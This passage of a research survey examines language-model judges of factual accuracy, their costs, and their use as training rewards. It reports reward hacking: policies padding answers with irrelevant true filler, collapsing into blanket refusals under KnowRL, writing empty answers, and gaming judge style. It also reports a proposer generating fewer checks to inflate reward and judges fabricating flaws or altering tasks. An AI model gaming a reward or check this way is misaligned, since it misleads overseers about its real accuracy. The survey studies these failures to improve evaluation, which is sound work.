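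*Task Matters* (2025) describes the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on a reading of cases where the model and human annotators disagreed. It also warns that the problem may be worse in stronger models, though it infers this from how GPT-5.2 behaves when a text conflicts with the model's memory. A reference answer is about as explicit as evidence can be. Search snippets are usually vaguer, so a judge probably relies more on memory when using them.

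Memory can also make a judge too lenient. The judges that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested tended to pass details that were true but absent from the source. The remembered details were correct, so these verdicts are not hallucinations, but they too come from answering without using the evidence.

### Inventions on record

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies that used language models as judges. It reports that some judges misdescribed the response, fabricated flaws in it, or changed the task. In its most concrete example, a prototype built on GPT-4o had to assess matching tasks in a benchmark on clinical trial design, but it altered the matching problems and then "solved" the altered versions.

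Other failures in the review are closer to misreading. Language models judging diagnostic coding confused chronic conditions with newly inferred diagnoses and misunderstood terms in their own instructions, which made the coding models look better than they were.

These cases show that judges fabricate, but not how often. Studies that compare a judge with experts usually report overall agreement or correlation, which do not distinguish invented flaws from other wrong verdicts.

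### Errors that judge and writer share

A judge is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that wrote the text. This is doubtful because language models learn from much the same material, and models from one developer share even more of it. If a popular website gives the wrong year for the opening of a lighthouse, the writer may repeat the date and the judge may accept it. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues warns that a GPT judge may give high marks to GPT-written clinical text because neither model can recognize the error.

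If a text contains 30 false claims and the judge misses 20% of them at random, six get through. Now suppose the judge shares the beliefs behind 15 of those claims and accepts all 15. It still misses 20% of the rest, so 18 get through. An audit of the same judge on another model's writing would not reveal this higher miss rate, and running the judge again would not catch the 15 errors it shares.

A judge can also share an error because it reads the claim before the page. After reading "opened in 1936", it may look for a way to confirm the date instead of checking which date the page gives.

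### MARCH: hiding the answer from the checker

*MARCH* (Multi-Agent Reinforced Check for Hallucination; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method from Alibaba that aims to prevent this confirmation bias. One model plays three roles. The Solver answers a question from a set of retrieved documents. The Proposer turns each important number in that answer into a question. The Checker receives these questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answer. For each question, it must state its evidence and then give a number or "Cannot answer". It does this several times, and the most common reply is used.

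For the Torvask biography, the Proposer would ask what year the Skarvholm lighthouse opened and store 1936 as the Solver's answer. The Checker, which never sees 1936, would read the page and reply 1938. A program would then find the mismatch. But the Proposer's instructions cover only numbers, so the system would not check whether Torvask was born in Bergen.

The reward is 0 if every number matches and −1 if any number differs. Training updates the model in both its roles, Solver and Checker. Li and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, one on biomedical questions and one on general questions, both without reference answers. On two hallucination benchmarks, RAGTruth and FaithBench, the average share of responses consistent with the evidence rose from 55.2% to 74.9% for the biomedical version and 75.2% for the general one. On FACTS Grounding, where a response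 must stay within one long document, the score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% for the biomedical version and 80.1% for the general one.

A larger Alibaba model, which was not used to compute the reward, graded these tests. The gains are large, but the reported figures probably overstate them, because Li and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks.

Li and colleagues also varied parts of the method. Training the Checker as well as the Solver made almost no difference to the hallucination scores with general data (79.6% on average either way) and added about three points with biomedical data. It helped more on multi-step reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 31.6% to 37.8% with general data. The all-or-nothing reward averaged 61.3% over all tests, against 55.5% for a penalty proportional to the share of wrong claims. With biomedical data, rewards of −1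 and 0 gave 59.1%, against 50.4% for 0 and 1. Those two scales differ only by a constant, which would cancel in GRPO, but Li and colleagues used PPO. They think the explicit penalty suppresses hallucinations more strongly.

These results support the method as a whole, but none of the comparisons isolates the effect of hiding the answer from the Checker, so the case for hiding it still rests mostly on argument. Measuring that effect would require running the same pipeline with a Checker that can see the answer.

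During training, the Proposer also generated fewer and fewer questions, which raised the reward without improving accuracy because there were fewer chances for a mismatch. Instructing it to generate at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

### Five judges and a dental coach

Blinding does not prevent inventions unrelated to the writer's answer. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) gave five judges the same responses to see how much they differ on what counts as a hallucination. The responses came from two versions of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, based on the small models Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. Each version answered 200 test scenarios. The judges had to flag any response that presented an invented or unsupported claim as fact, or that added details about the patient. They had no reference answer for this task,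 so they could check statements about dentistry only against their own knowledge.

| Judge | Qwen coach: flagged | Granite coach: flagged | Flags that no other judge raised | Flags that another judge confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 39 of 121 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 15 of 74 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 8 of 69 | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2 of 51 | 96% |
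| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3 of 16 | 81% |

Gemma looks far more trustworthy than GPT-6.1 Sol in the last column, but part of that gap is arithmetic. Suppose all five judges had flagged responses at random, each at its own overall rate. The chance that at least one of the other four would confirm a Gemma flag is

1 − 0.698 × 0.815 × 0.828 × 0.960 ≈ 0.55,

where each factor is the share of responses that one of those judges left unflagged. For GPT-6.1 Sol the same calculation gives 0.44. Gemma's flags are easier to confirm because one of the judges confirming them is GPT-6.1 Sol, which flags the most. The rest of the gap is real disagreement.

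Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol alone reports that the coach invented a prescription for a blood thinner. If the coach did mention one and the scenario doesn't, the flag is correct and the other four judges missed the error. If the coach never mentioned a prescription, the judge made up the flaw. Reading the response would settle this case, but a disputed statement about gum disease needs an expert, and no dental hygiene expert has graded these responses. Counting votes can't replace an expert, because judges can all miss the same error or flag a correct statement based on the same false belief.

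The uncertainty affects the conclusions. By GPT-6.1 Sol's count, 30% of all the responses contain a hallucination, but this falls to 20.5% if its 39 unconfirmed flags are all false. Its count also puts the Qwen coach's hallucination rate 17.5 percentage points above the Granite coach's, whereas the difference is between 1 and 3.5 points by the other judges' counts. Without the unconfirmed flags, GPT-6.1 Sol's gap shrinks to 8 points. DeShong and colleagues propose including these flags in a later expert review.

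### Does a judge favour its own family?

A judge may also be lenient toward text from its own model family, a bias called *self-preference*. DeShong and colleagues tested for this by comparing how each judge scored the Qwen and Granite coaches. A Qwen judge with this bias should flag the Qwen coach less often, relative to the Granite coach, than a neutral judge does. The Qwen judge flagged the Qwen coach 3.0 points more often than the Granite coach, and Gemma, the neutral judge, flagged it 2.5 points more often. The half-point difference was in the opposite direction from self-preference and well within the margin of error (−6.5 to +7.5 points). Across seven measures of quality, neither the Qwen judge nor the Granite judge met the criterion for bias.

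This is weak evidence that there was none, because the margins are wide and both coaches had learned from feedback written by Claude Sonnet 5, so they may no longer write much like other models in their families. DeShong and colleagues also tested whether the Claude judge favoured coaches with more Claude-written training data, and found no consistent pattern.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) checks a judge more directly, by comparing it with human labels. Two annotators labeled 150 examples that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had judged, and the judge agreed closely with them on whether a response was a hallucination (kappa 0.80 and 0.86). It did about equally well on its own model's responses and on those of GPT-5-nano, so Sharma and colleagues found no self-preference. However, the sample is small,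 and the judge was given the relevant document. A judge without the document has more opportunity to repeat its own model's mistakes.

### What the remedies leave in place

The simplest remedy is to instruct the judge to use only the evidence. This instruction is weak, because judges given swapped references went by their own beliefs even when the reference contradicted them. A strict instruction can also cause false alarms. The MARCH Checker, for example, is not allowed to infer anything the documents don't state explicitly, so it may answer "Cannot answer" where a person would draw the obvious conclusion.

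Requiring quotations is a stronger safeguard because a program can verify them. If the judge must quote the sentence in which the biography makes a claim, a simple text search will expose a claim or a second date of death that the judge invented. If it must also quote its evidence, the program can catch invented passages too. But the judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real passage, and it can't quote evidence that was never retrieved. MARCH requires the Checker to state its evidence, but Li and colleagues did not test what that requirement adds.

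Blind checking keeps the writer's answer from biasing the checker, but it doesn't catch errors that both make. In MARCH, the writer and checker are the same model, and if both misread a table in the same way, their numbers match and the error earns full reward. The Proposer does see the answer, so it can still write a question about something the answer never stated. "Cannot answer" also counts as a mismatch, so a failed search is still scored as an error.

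A judge from a different model family should share fewer factual errors with the model it checks, but it will still share those that are common on the web, and it also fabricates claims of its own. Judges from different families also disagree a good deal. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same hallucination label to 80.5% of responses, compared with about 63% expected by chance.

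Panels of judges work best against hallucinated errors that only one judge reports. If three judges each raise a false alarm on 10% of clean responses, independently of each other, a majority does so on only 2.8%. If the false alarms all come from a shared belief, the rate stays at 10%. Voting also discards real errors that only one judge catches. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle error, a majority notices it only 35% of the time.

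Liu and colleagues tested a method in which the most accurate decision model judges each case first and passes it to the next model only if its confidence is low, rather than every judge getting an equal vote. This raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single decision model on three of five types of hallucination. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Liu and colleagues chose the share of cases to pass on using the same test items. The method also can't correct a mistake that the first model makes with high confidence.

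In the dental study, a majority vote would have discarded all 39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's unconfirmed flags, whether or not they identified real errors. The healthcare review by Li and colleagues suggests using disagreement between judges to decide which cases a person should review. An expert would then see those 39 flags, but not the errors that all five judges missed.

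## What does a judgement cost?

Most remedies for a judge's hallucinations involve more judging. A panel of three judges, for example, costs about three times as much as one. Whether that is affordable depends on the price of a single judgement, which depends on the number of claims in the response, the tokens the judge reads and writes, the searches, and the waiting time. A token is the unit of text that language models process and companies charge for. An English word is usually one or two tokens.

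### Calls, searches and prices

Each claim-counting pipeline calls a language model many times for one text. *FASTFACT* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum number of calls for a text with N sentences and M claims. FActScore and VeriScore need N + M calls, one per sentence to extract the claims and one per claim to check it. SAFE needs N + (3 + k)M, where k is the number of search queries per claim, because it also rewrites each claim, tests its relevance and writes the search queries.

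The Torvask biography has five sentences and eight claims, so VeriScore needs 13 calls and eight searches. SAFE, with three queries per claim, needs 53 calls and 24 searches. Most responses that researchers want to check are much longer. Those in Wan and colleagues' test set average 465 words and 31 sentences.

The price of judging one response is

c = n_in · p_in + n_out · p_out + n_s · p_s,

where n_in, n_out and n_s are the numbers of tokens read, tokens written and searches, and each p is the price of one unit. The token prices here are those that *DeepFact* (2026) lists for OpenAI's models on 23 December 2025. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.40 and $1.60. For searches, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, give $35 per thousand requests, Google's price for web search with its model Gemini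 2.5 Pro. Prices change quickly, so the dollar amounts below are worked examples.

### FActScore and VeriScore on the same responses

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both pipelines on the same 50 responses. Both used the same 14-billion-parameter model as the judge, running on two H100 graphics processors (GPUs), so the differences come from the pipelines. The last three rows of the table apply the prices above to the paper's averages.

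| Average per response | FActScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 52 | 33 |
| Tokens read | 55,700 | 335,900 |
| Tokens written | 5,700 | 3,400 |
| Time with calls in series | 198 s | 234 s |
| Time with calls in parallel | 10.6 s | 10.9 s |
| Token cost, GPT-4.1 mini | $0.03 | $0.14 |
| Token cost, GPT-4.1 | $0.16 | $0.70 |
| Search cost at $35 per thousand | $1.81 | $1.14 |

At these prices the searches cost more than the tokens, even for VeriScore with the more expensive model. Services that sell search results without a language model usually charge less. At a tenth of the price, VeriScore's searches would cost 11 cents, slightly less than its tokens on GPT-4.1 mini. FActScore can avoid the search fee by using a downloaded copy of Wikipedia, which is partly why Huang and Chen chose Wikipedia over Google.

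VeriScore reads six times as many tokens as FActScore, probably because of its prompts, though Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. VeriScore reads about 10,300 tokens per search, compared with about 1,080 for FActScore. It shows the judge up to ten search results for each claim, but Wan and colleagues found that a snippet averages only 24 words, so ten snippets with their titles and addresses probably come to no more than 1,000 tokens. Most of the other 9,000 must be text that doesn't depend on the evidence, such as instructions and worked examples, which the pipeline sends with every call.

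If so, the token count somewhat overstates VeriScore's cost. Software that runs language models can store and reuse its computation for an opening passage that many prompts share, so processing the same instructions for the thirtieth time can take much less computation than the first time.

The number of tokens read has little effect on the waiting time. FActScore reads far fewer tokens than VeriScore, but both pipelines take about 11 seconds with up to 100 requests running at once. A model processes the tokens it reads largely together but writes its answer one token at a time, and each search adds a delay. FActScore writes more and searches more often than VeriScore.

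### From one response to a training run

If the judge supplies the reward, the bill for a whole run is

C = (prompts per step) × (rollouts per prompt) × (steps) × c.

Li and colleagues trained on 64 prompts per step with eight rollouts each, which gives 512 responses. Two passes through their 13,230 prompts take about 413 steps and produce about 212,000 responses. Scoring all of them with VeriScore would have required 71 billion input tokens and 6.9 million searches. The tokens would have cost about $30,000 on GPT-4.1 mini, and the searches about $242,000.

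Li and colleagues trained with their own reward rather than VeriScore. In the weighting they preferred, half of its factual part comes from comparing each response with a checklist of facts verified in advance, and half from a trained model that scores each claim without searching. Computing the rewards for one step took 127 seconds with this method and 1,056 seconds with a reward based on FActScore. Li and colleagues describe this as a 5.4-fold reduction, but it is 8.3-fold. The 5.4 figure is correct for the whole step, which also includes 35 seconds to generate the responses and about 50 seconds for everything else, for totals of 212 and 1,141 seconds.

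With FActScore, the judge takes 93% of the time in each training step, and training can't continue until the rewards arrive. Li and colleagues also point out that search services limit how many requests a customer can make, and that one slow reward delays the entire run when it also includes other tasks, such as mathematics.

The method first requires preparing the checklist and training the scoring model, which took about 20 hours on four GPUs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this preparation included checking about 693,000 claims against a local copy of Wikipedia. Since the method saves 929 seconds per step, it recovers those 20 hours after about 78 steps. The full run is about five times as long, and later runs can reuse the checklist and the scoring model.

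### Goodfire's $344,064

Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, compared the two kinds of reward in dollars. Their cheap signal uses small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They estimated what it would have cost to use Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search instead, over the first 300 steps of training:

32,768 samples × 300 steps × $35 / 1,000 = $344,064.

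Computing the rewards with the cheap signal took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost about $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. The judge would have cost 90 times as much.

A "sample" in this calculation is a short passage, about 180 tokens on average, in which the policy corrects or retracts a claim that the classifiers suspect is false. Each step has 32 attempts at each of 1,024 suspect claims, or 32,768 samples. The estimate covers 9.8 million checks of one claim each, with one search per check. Checking whole responses with dozens of claims would cost far more.

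Prasad and colleagues call their figure for Gemini an underestimate, with good reason. It covers the search fee but not the tokens. Reading the roughly 3,500 tokens of each training sequence would have added 34 billion tokens, or about $69,000 at GPT-4.1's price. They also assume that the system scores only the samples it uses. In practice, it prepares up to twice as many suspect claims as it needs, because it drops any group whose rewards are all equal. The $3,818 already includes this surplus because it is based on logged time. Finally, they assume that Gemini answers instantly.

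Other assumptions make the judge look more expensive than it has to be. The estimate charges for 32 separate searches per group, although all 32 attempts in a group concern the same claim. If each group shared one search, the run would need 307,200 searches, which would cost $10,752. That is a lower limit, because a correction can introduce a fact that the first search didn't cover. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate reward might also train the policy in fewer steps.

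The largest cost left out of the estimate for the cheaper reward is that of grading its training data. The classifiers that compute the reward were trained on about 659,000 corrections and retractions, which Gemini graded using web search. At $35 per thousand requests, the grading cost about $23,000, six times as much as the computing. Including it reduces the reward's cost advantage over the judge from 90-fold to about 13-fold.

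Gemini also checked about five million claims, twice each and in batches of ten, to train the classifiers that find suspect claims. This took about a million more requests and cost about $35,000. A training run that used Gemini as the reward would also need these classifiers, unless Gemini searched every response for errors itself. All the labelling is a one-time expense, so the cost advantage grows with each further run that uses the same classifiers.

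### Judging every rollout or a sample

Users of a validation oracle can choose how many responses it scores. To score 2,000, VeriScore reads about 0.67 billion tokens. Goodfire's training run had 9.8 million samples. If a run produced that many full responses, VeriScore would read about 3.3 trillion tokens to score them all, nearly 5,000 times as many.

That comparison exaggerates the usual difference, because Goodfire's samples were short passages about single claims. The run that Li and colleagues describe is more typical of training on whole responses. It uses 71 billion tokens, 106 times as many as the validation sample. With GPT-4.1 mini and searches at $35 per thousand, the sample costs about $2,600 and the full run about $271,000.

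Cheaper searches or a cheaper model would lower both bills but leave the ratio between them the same, since it depends only on the number of responses. The savings could still make dense judging affordable. If searches cost a tenth as much, the full run would cost about $54,000, which a large company might consider reasonable for an important model.

A validation oracle judges only a sample of responses, so its users can afford a much better judge for the same money. Using GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4.1 mini raises the cost of judging the sample to about $3,700. Human annotators, at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid in 2023, would cost $8,000 for 2,000 responses, compared with about $850,000 for the full run. The cheap signal still has to score every rollout, so users pay for both the signal and the oracle.

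### What engineering can save

The best evidence that a judge can run fast enough for training comes from Chen and colleagues at Meta, who used a faster version of VeriScore as a reward in online training. The original works mostly in sequence and took about two minutes per response. Their version extracts claims from all the sentences in one batch, runs the searches at the same time, and checks all the claims in another batch. Multiple copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, do the extraction and checking. These changes cut the average time to less than five seconds per response. They kept the original for the final evaluation so that their results would be comparable with earlier work.

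This saves waiting time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation or searching by much. In Li and colleagues' measurements, running VeriScore's calls in parallel made it more than 20 times faster, but the number of tokens it read fell only from 335,900 to 334,100 and the number of searches stayed at 33. A developer who pays by the token or the search therefore saves almost nothing, but one who rents GPUs by the hour saves money because the training hardware spends less time waiting. That developer needs enough machines to handle many requests at once.

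To reduce the cost of a judgement, the pipeline has to read less, search less or use a cheaper model. The single-pass checker from Rajendhran and colleagues reads less, at about 4,000 tokens of evidence per response. *DeepFact* has the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini summarize long documents before GPT-4.1 verifies the claims, so the cheaper model does most of the reading.

FaStFact, Wan and colleagues' pipeline, needs fewer calls and searches. It extracts claims from large chunks of text instead of single sentences. In the same call, the model labels each claim from memory as supported, unsupported, irrelevant or unsure. The program accepts a definite label only if the model gave it a probability above a set threshold, and searches for evidence on the remaining claims. With w sentences per chunk and a fraction p of claims that still need checking, FaStFact makes N/w + pM calls.

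How much this saves depends on the subject. For the Torvask biography, a model could confidently confirm that Bergen lies on the west coast of Norway but should be unable to confirm claims about an obscure engineer. Checking the biography would take eight calls (one to extract the claims and seven to check them) and seven searches, compared with VeriScore's 13 calls and eight searches. For a famous person, the model might skip most of the searches. The savings are likely to be smallest on obscure subjects, where models also tend to hallucinate most.

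FaStFact uses some of its savings to get better evidence. It downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, and selects the most relevant passages for the judge, so each claim it does check can require more reading than it would with snippets. Wan and colleagues still report a lower token cost per response than for the other pipelines they tested.

Larger chunks didn't make the extraction worse. The number of extracted claims came closest to the human count when a chunk held at least 28 sentences. Skipping searches is riskier, because a false claim that the model confidently remembers as true would pass unchecked. Over the whole test set, FaStFact's average score was 0.78, close to the 0.79 based on human annotation. On biographies it was much too high, at 0.68 compared with 0.52. Those averages don't show whether the skipped searches caused this gap, so a developer who wants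 to save money by skipping searches should first compare the scores with and without them.

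## What happens when the judge's count is the training reward?

A developer who can afford to judge every rollout can use the judge's count directly as the reward. The strongest results from doing this come from Chen and colleagues at Meta, who trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward built on VeriScore. An earlier method from 2024, RLFH, turned the verdict on each statement into a reward for the tokens that expressed it. Chen and colleagues instead give each response a single number. With S supported claims out of T, it is

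r = S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · w.

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. The third keeps answers relevant. In it, w is 1 if a language model rates the response higher than one that the untrained model wrote for the same question, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the Torvask biography gets 6/9 = 0.67 for precision, 0.02 for detail, and 0.1 if w = 1. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

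Chen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the most precise of its own sampled answers, then trained it with the reward on about 4,000 questions, with four rollouts each. On average over six sets of long-form questions, the share of claims that VeriScore rejected fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The number of supported claims per response rose from 23.5 to 29.0 while the number of unsupported claims halved, so the model did not gain precision by writing less. Its answers had not become less helpful, since GPT-4o preferred them to the untrained model's in 54.4% of comparisons.

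The detail term did not affect this result, because the main model used λ = 0. The first term alone slightly favours longer answers. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 10/11 = 0.91, and one with fifty scores 50/51 = 0.98.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, without fresh rollouts. It reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred its answers in only 37.8% of comparisons. The pairs were chosen for precision, with no relevance verdict. When Chen and colleagues trained on fresh rollouts with the precision term alone, the preference rate was 43.5%. Most of the difference seems to come from the relevance term, so it is not strong evidence for running the judge throughout training.

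The final evaluation used the original VeriScore, which runs on different models from the fast version in the reward, so the policy is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one judge. However, no person checked the answers, and both versions rely on web search results, so part of the gain could come from a preference for facts that are easy to find online.

### Full marks only for a clean answer

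Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different group, propose a much simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR, is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. The judge reads the whole response at once, without splitting it into claims. The Torvask biography would get 0 because it dates the lighthouse to 1936 and the page gives 1938. The rowing claim wouldn't affect the reward, since no document contradicts it.

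Training Qwen3-8B with the binary reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A graded VeriScore reward reduced it nearly as much, to 40.6%, but lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday instructions, from 54.7 to 42.2. The binary reward lowered that score only to 53.9.

Before training with Binary RAR, the model's biographies averaged 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterward they averaged 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. Training had removed most of the errors and almost none of the correct claims. On short questions where the model could answer "I don't know", its share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was as high as before, so training had not erased the facts.

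These results make a good case for the binary reward, but not against Meta's reward, because Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their graded reward as claim extraction and verification, with no relevance verdict. Meta's model also lost comparisons with its untrained version when its reward lacked that verdict. The binary reward's advantage on AlpacaEval was much smaller for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 41.7 before training, 43.0 with the binary reward and 38.4 with the graded one.

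The stopping rule further complicates the comparison. Training was to end if any of ten general benchmarks fell by more than 10%, and the paper reports its general results on those same benchmarks. This helps explain why the binary model kept its abilities. The graded model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, more than the rule allows, so the rule may not have applied equally to both runs.

### Short answers, filler and refusals

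*Reward hacking* is when a policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. When the reward is plain precision, the easiest way to do this is to write less, as in the one-sentence Torvask biography that scored 1.0. The extra 1 in Meta's formula removes most of this incentive, because a single true claim then scores only 1/2.

The binary reward has no such protection. A single safe sentence earns 1, and so does "I don't know". The Torvask biography could also earn 1 by saying that the lighthouse opened "in the 1930s". The penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the policy produced short, empty answers, and tripling the penalty solved the problem.

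A graded reward encourages the opposite trick, adding filler like the sentence about Bergen. Suppose a model knows little about a person and writes ten claims, four of them supported. The first term is then 4/11 = 0.36. If the model adds twenty true statements about the person's profession in general, the term rises to 24/31 = 0.77, although the biography has the same six errors and the reader learns nothing more about the person.

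In general, an extra claim with probability q of being supported raises the expected value of S / (T + 1) whenever

(S + q) / (T + 2) > S / (T + 1), which simplifies to q > S / (T + 1).

A claim therefore pays if it is safer than the current score. This discourages wild guesses, but a truism always qualifies.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and said that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered information on immigration law instead and gave a long list of correct facts about it. The answer was detailed and precise by VeriScore's count, but almost useless because it said so little about Wildes.

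The relevance term is their remedy. They tested it by training models with different parts of the reward:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
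| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims gave the answers that GPT-4o ranked lowest. Anyone who looked only at the judge's count would have chosen that model. Its answers contained more general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question.

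The relevance term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, which is enough to deter some padding but not all. If the Torvask biography gained two true but irrelevant claims, its first term would rise from 6/9 to 8/11, or by 0.06. Losing the relevance bonus would lower the reward by more than that. For the poorly known person above, twenty filler claims add 0.41, far more than the bonus. The incentive to pad is therefore greatest on subjects the model knows least about.

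Refusals can be just as profitable. KnowRL, a method for short questions, gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which exceeds 1 only if p is above 2/3. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.8 per question by answering and 1 by refusing everything.

Amatya and colleagues observed this collapse when they retrained KnowRL. In four runs, refusals reached 97% to 100% by the last fifth of training. Two runs used the settings in the released code, and the other two skipped the supervised stage that should come first. When they included that stage and used the lower learning rate given in the KnowRL paper, refusals stayed near 0.2% for 150 steps. The reward favours refusal in both cases, so whether the policy learns to exploit it depends on training details.

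Refusals can also make a test score misleading. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, the model that KnowRL started from refused 51 and answered nine correctly. The released KnowRL model refused 465 and answered two correctly. The official score leaves out refusals, so it rose from 2.0% (9/449) to 5.7% (2/35).

### Five methods, tested again

Amatya and colleagues retrained models with five methods meant to make them more factual, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any method. They first tested each method in a setup close to the original, then used all five to train Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results using the same questions and judges. The last two columns of the table come from this second comparison.

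| Method | What it rewards | Result in the original setup | Precision on biographies | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 35.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | Responses with a larger share of supported claims | More factual, but less helpful than published | 33.8% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign (Huang and Chen) | Responses and sentences that SAFE approves | Released model improved; retrained model got worse | 34.3% | 43.5% |
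| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals and supported reasoning | Similar behaviour, lower reward | 28.1% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Precision and relevance | Small rise in precision, less detail | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | Correct short answers and suitable refusals | Gains on two of four datasets; no refusals | 37.4% | 17.0% |

None of the methods gave a substantial gain on the common benchmark, although two differences in favour of a trained model were statistically significant.

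After irrelevant claims were removed, FAITH's precision on biographies was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model. FAITH's supervised stage uses short answers to quiz questions, and after it the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. These biographies contained an average of 0.6 claims, of which 0.4 were supported. FAITH's F1@20, which also counts recall, was 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the untrained model.

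With Meta's reward, the gain in F1@20 disappeared at a larger K. When irrelevant claims were removed, the score on biographies rose from 0.325 to 0.342. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause this rise, because before those claims were removed, the model scored 0.394 after supervised training alone and 0.383 after reinforcement learning.

The large drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA also came from the supervised stage. The model's accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% before reinforcement learning began. Training with the reward then had little effect on the score, and the same was true of the other methods' final stages.

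This result is weak evidence against the reward from Meta, because the policy had hardly learned from it. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. They also trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training, but both groups used the same rate. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have reproduced the published gains, or it might have produced more filler.

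The same caution applies to the evidence on reward hacking. Amatya and colleagues found responses that strayed from the question and still earned a high factual reward. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model said it had no information and described the Shaolin Temple instead. That response earned 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67. These examples come from a first run that mistakenly left out the relevance term, although adding it back made no measurable difference.

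These results show that filler raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to write more of it. On biographies, the relevance filter removed 12% of the untrained model's supported claims and 11% of the trained model's. On general questions, it removed 20% before training and 25% after. Meta's preference table is better evidence that a policy learns to exploit the reward, because those models had trained for much longer.

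The comparison also includes only one method, the reward from Meta, that has a judge count the claims in every long answer during training. Of the other four, FLAME and FactAlign learn from responses collected and scored in advance, while KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions. Binary RAR was not included. Each method had one training run on the common benchmark, so nobody knows how much the results would vary with another random seed. The study does show that the published gains are not easy to obtain with the released code and a modest budget.

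### What a false alarm does to the reward

Even without reward hacking, the judge makes mistakes, and how much each one lowers the reward depends on the reward's form. Suppose a response contains 50 correct claims and the judge wrongly rejects one. A reward of S / (T + 1), where S is the number of claims the judge accepts and T is the total number of claims, falls from 50/51 to 49/51, a loss of about 0.02, while an all-or-nothing reward falls from 1 to 0.

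If the judge checked claims one by one and wrongly flagged 2% of correct ones, independently of each other, a correct answer with 50 claims would pass with probability

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

A correct answer with ten claims would pass 82% of the time. The policy would therefore earn more than twice as much on average from short correct answers as from long ones. VeriScore's actual error rate is much higher. In the audit described earlier, it rejected 19% of the claims that both annotators called supported, and at that rate a correct ten-claim answer would pass only 12% of the time.

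Binary RAR may avoid most of this problem. It makes one judgement per response, so errors can't accumulate across 50 separate verdicts. It also checks only for contradictions, whereas many of a claim-counting judge's false alarms occur because the search found nothing useful. If the retrieved documents are all irrelevant, they can't contradict any response, so every rollout for that question gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that question.

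Experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest that both features matter. When they turned VeriScore into a binary reward, giving 1 to any response that scored above 0.5, general quality still fell. When they used a graded reward that penalized only contradicted claims, the policy produced correct but less relevant statements. Using the same judge's rating from 0 to 10 as the reward also failed, because the policy learned which styles the judge rated highly.

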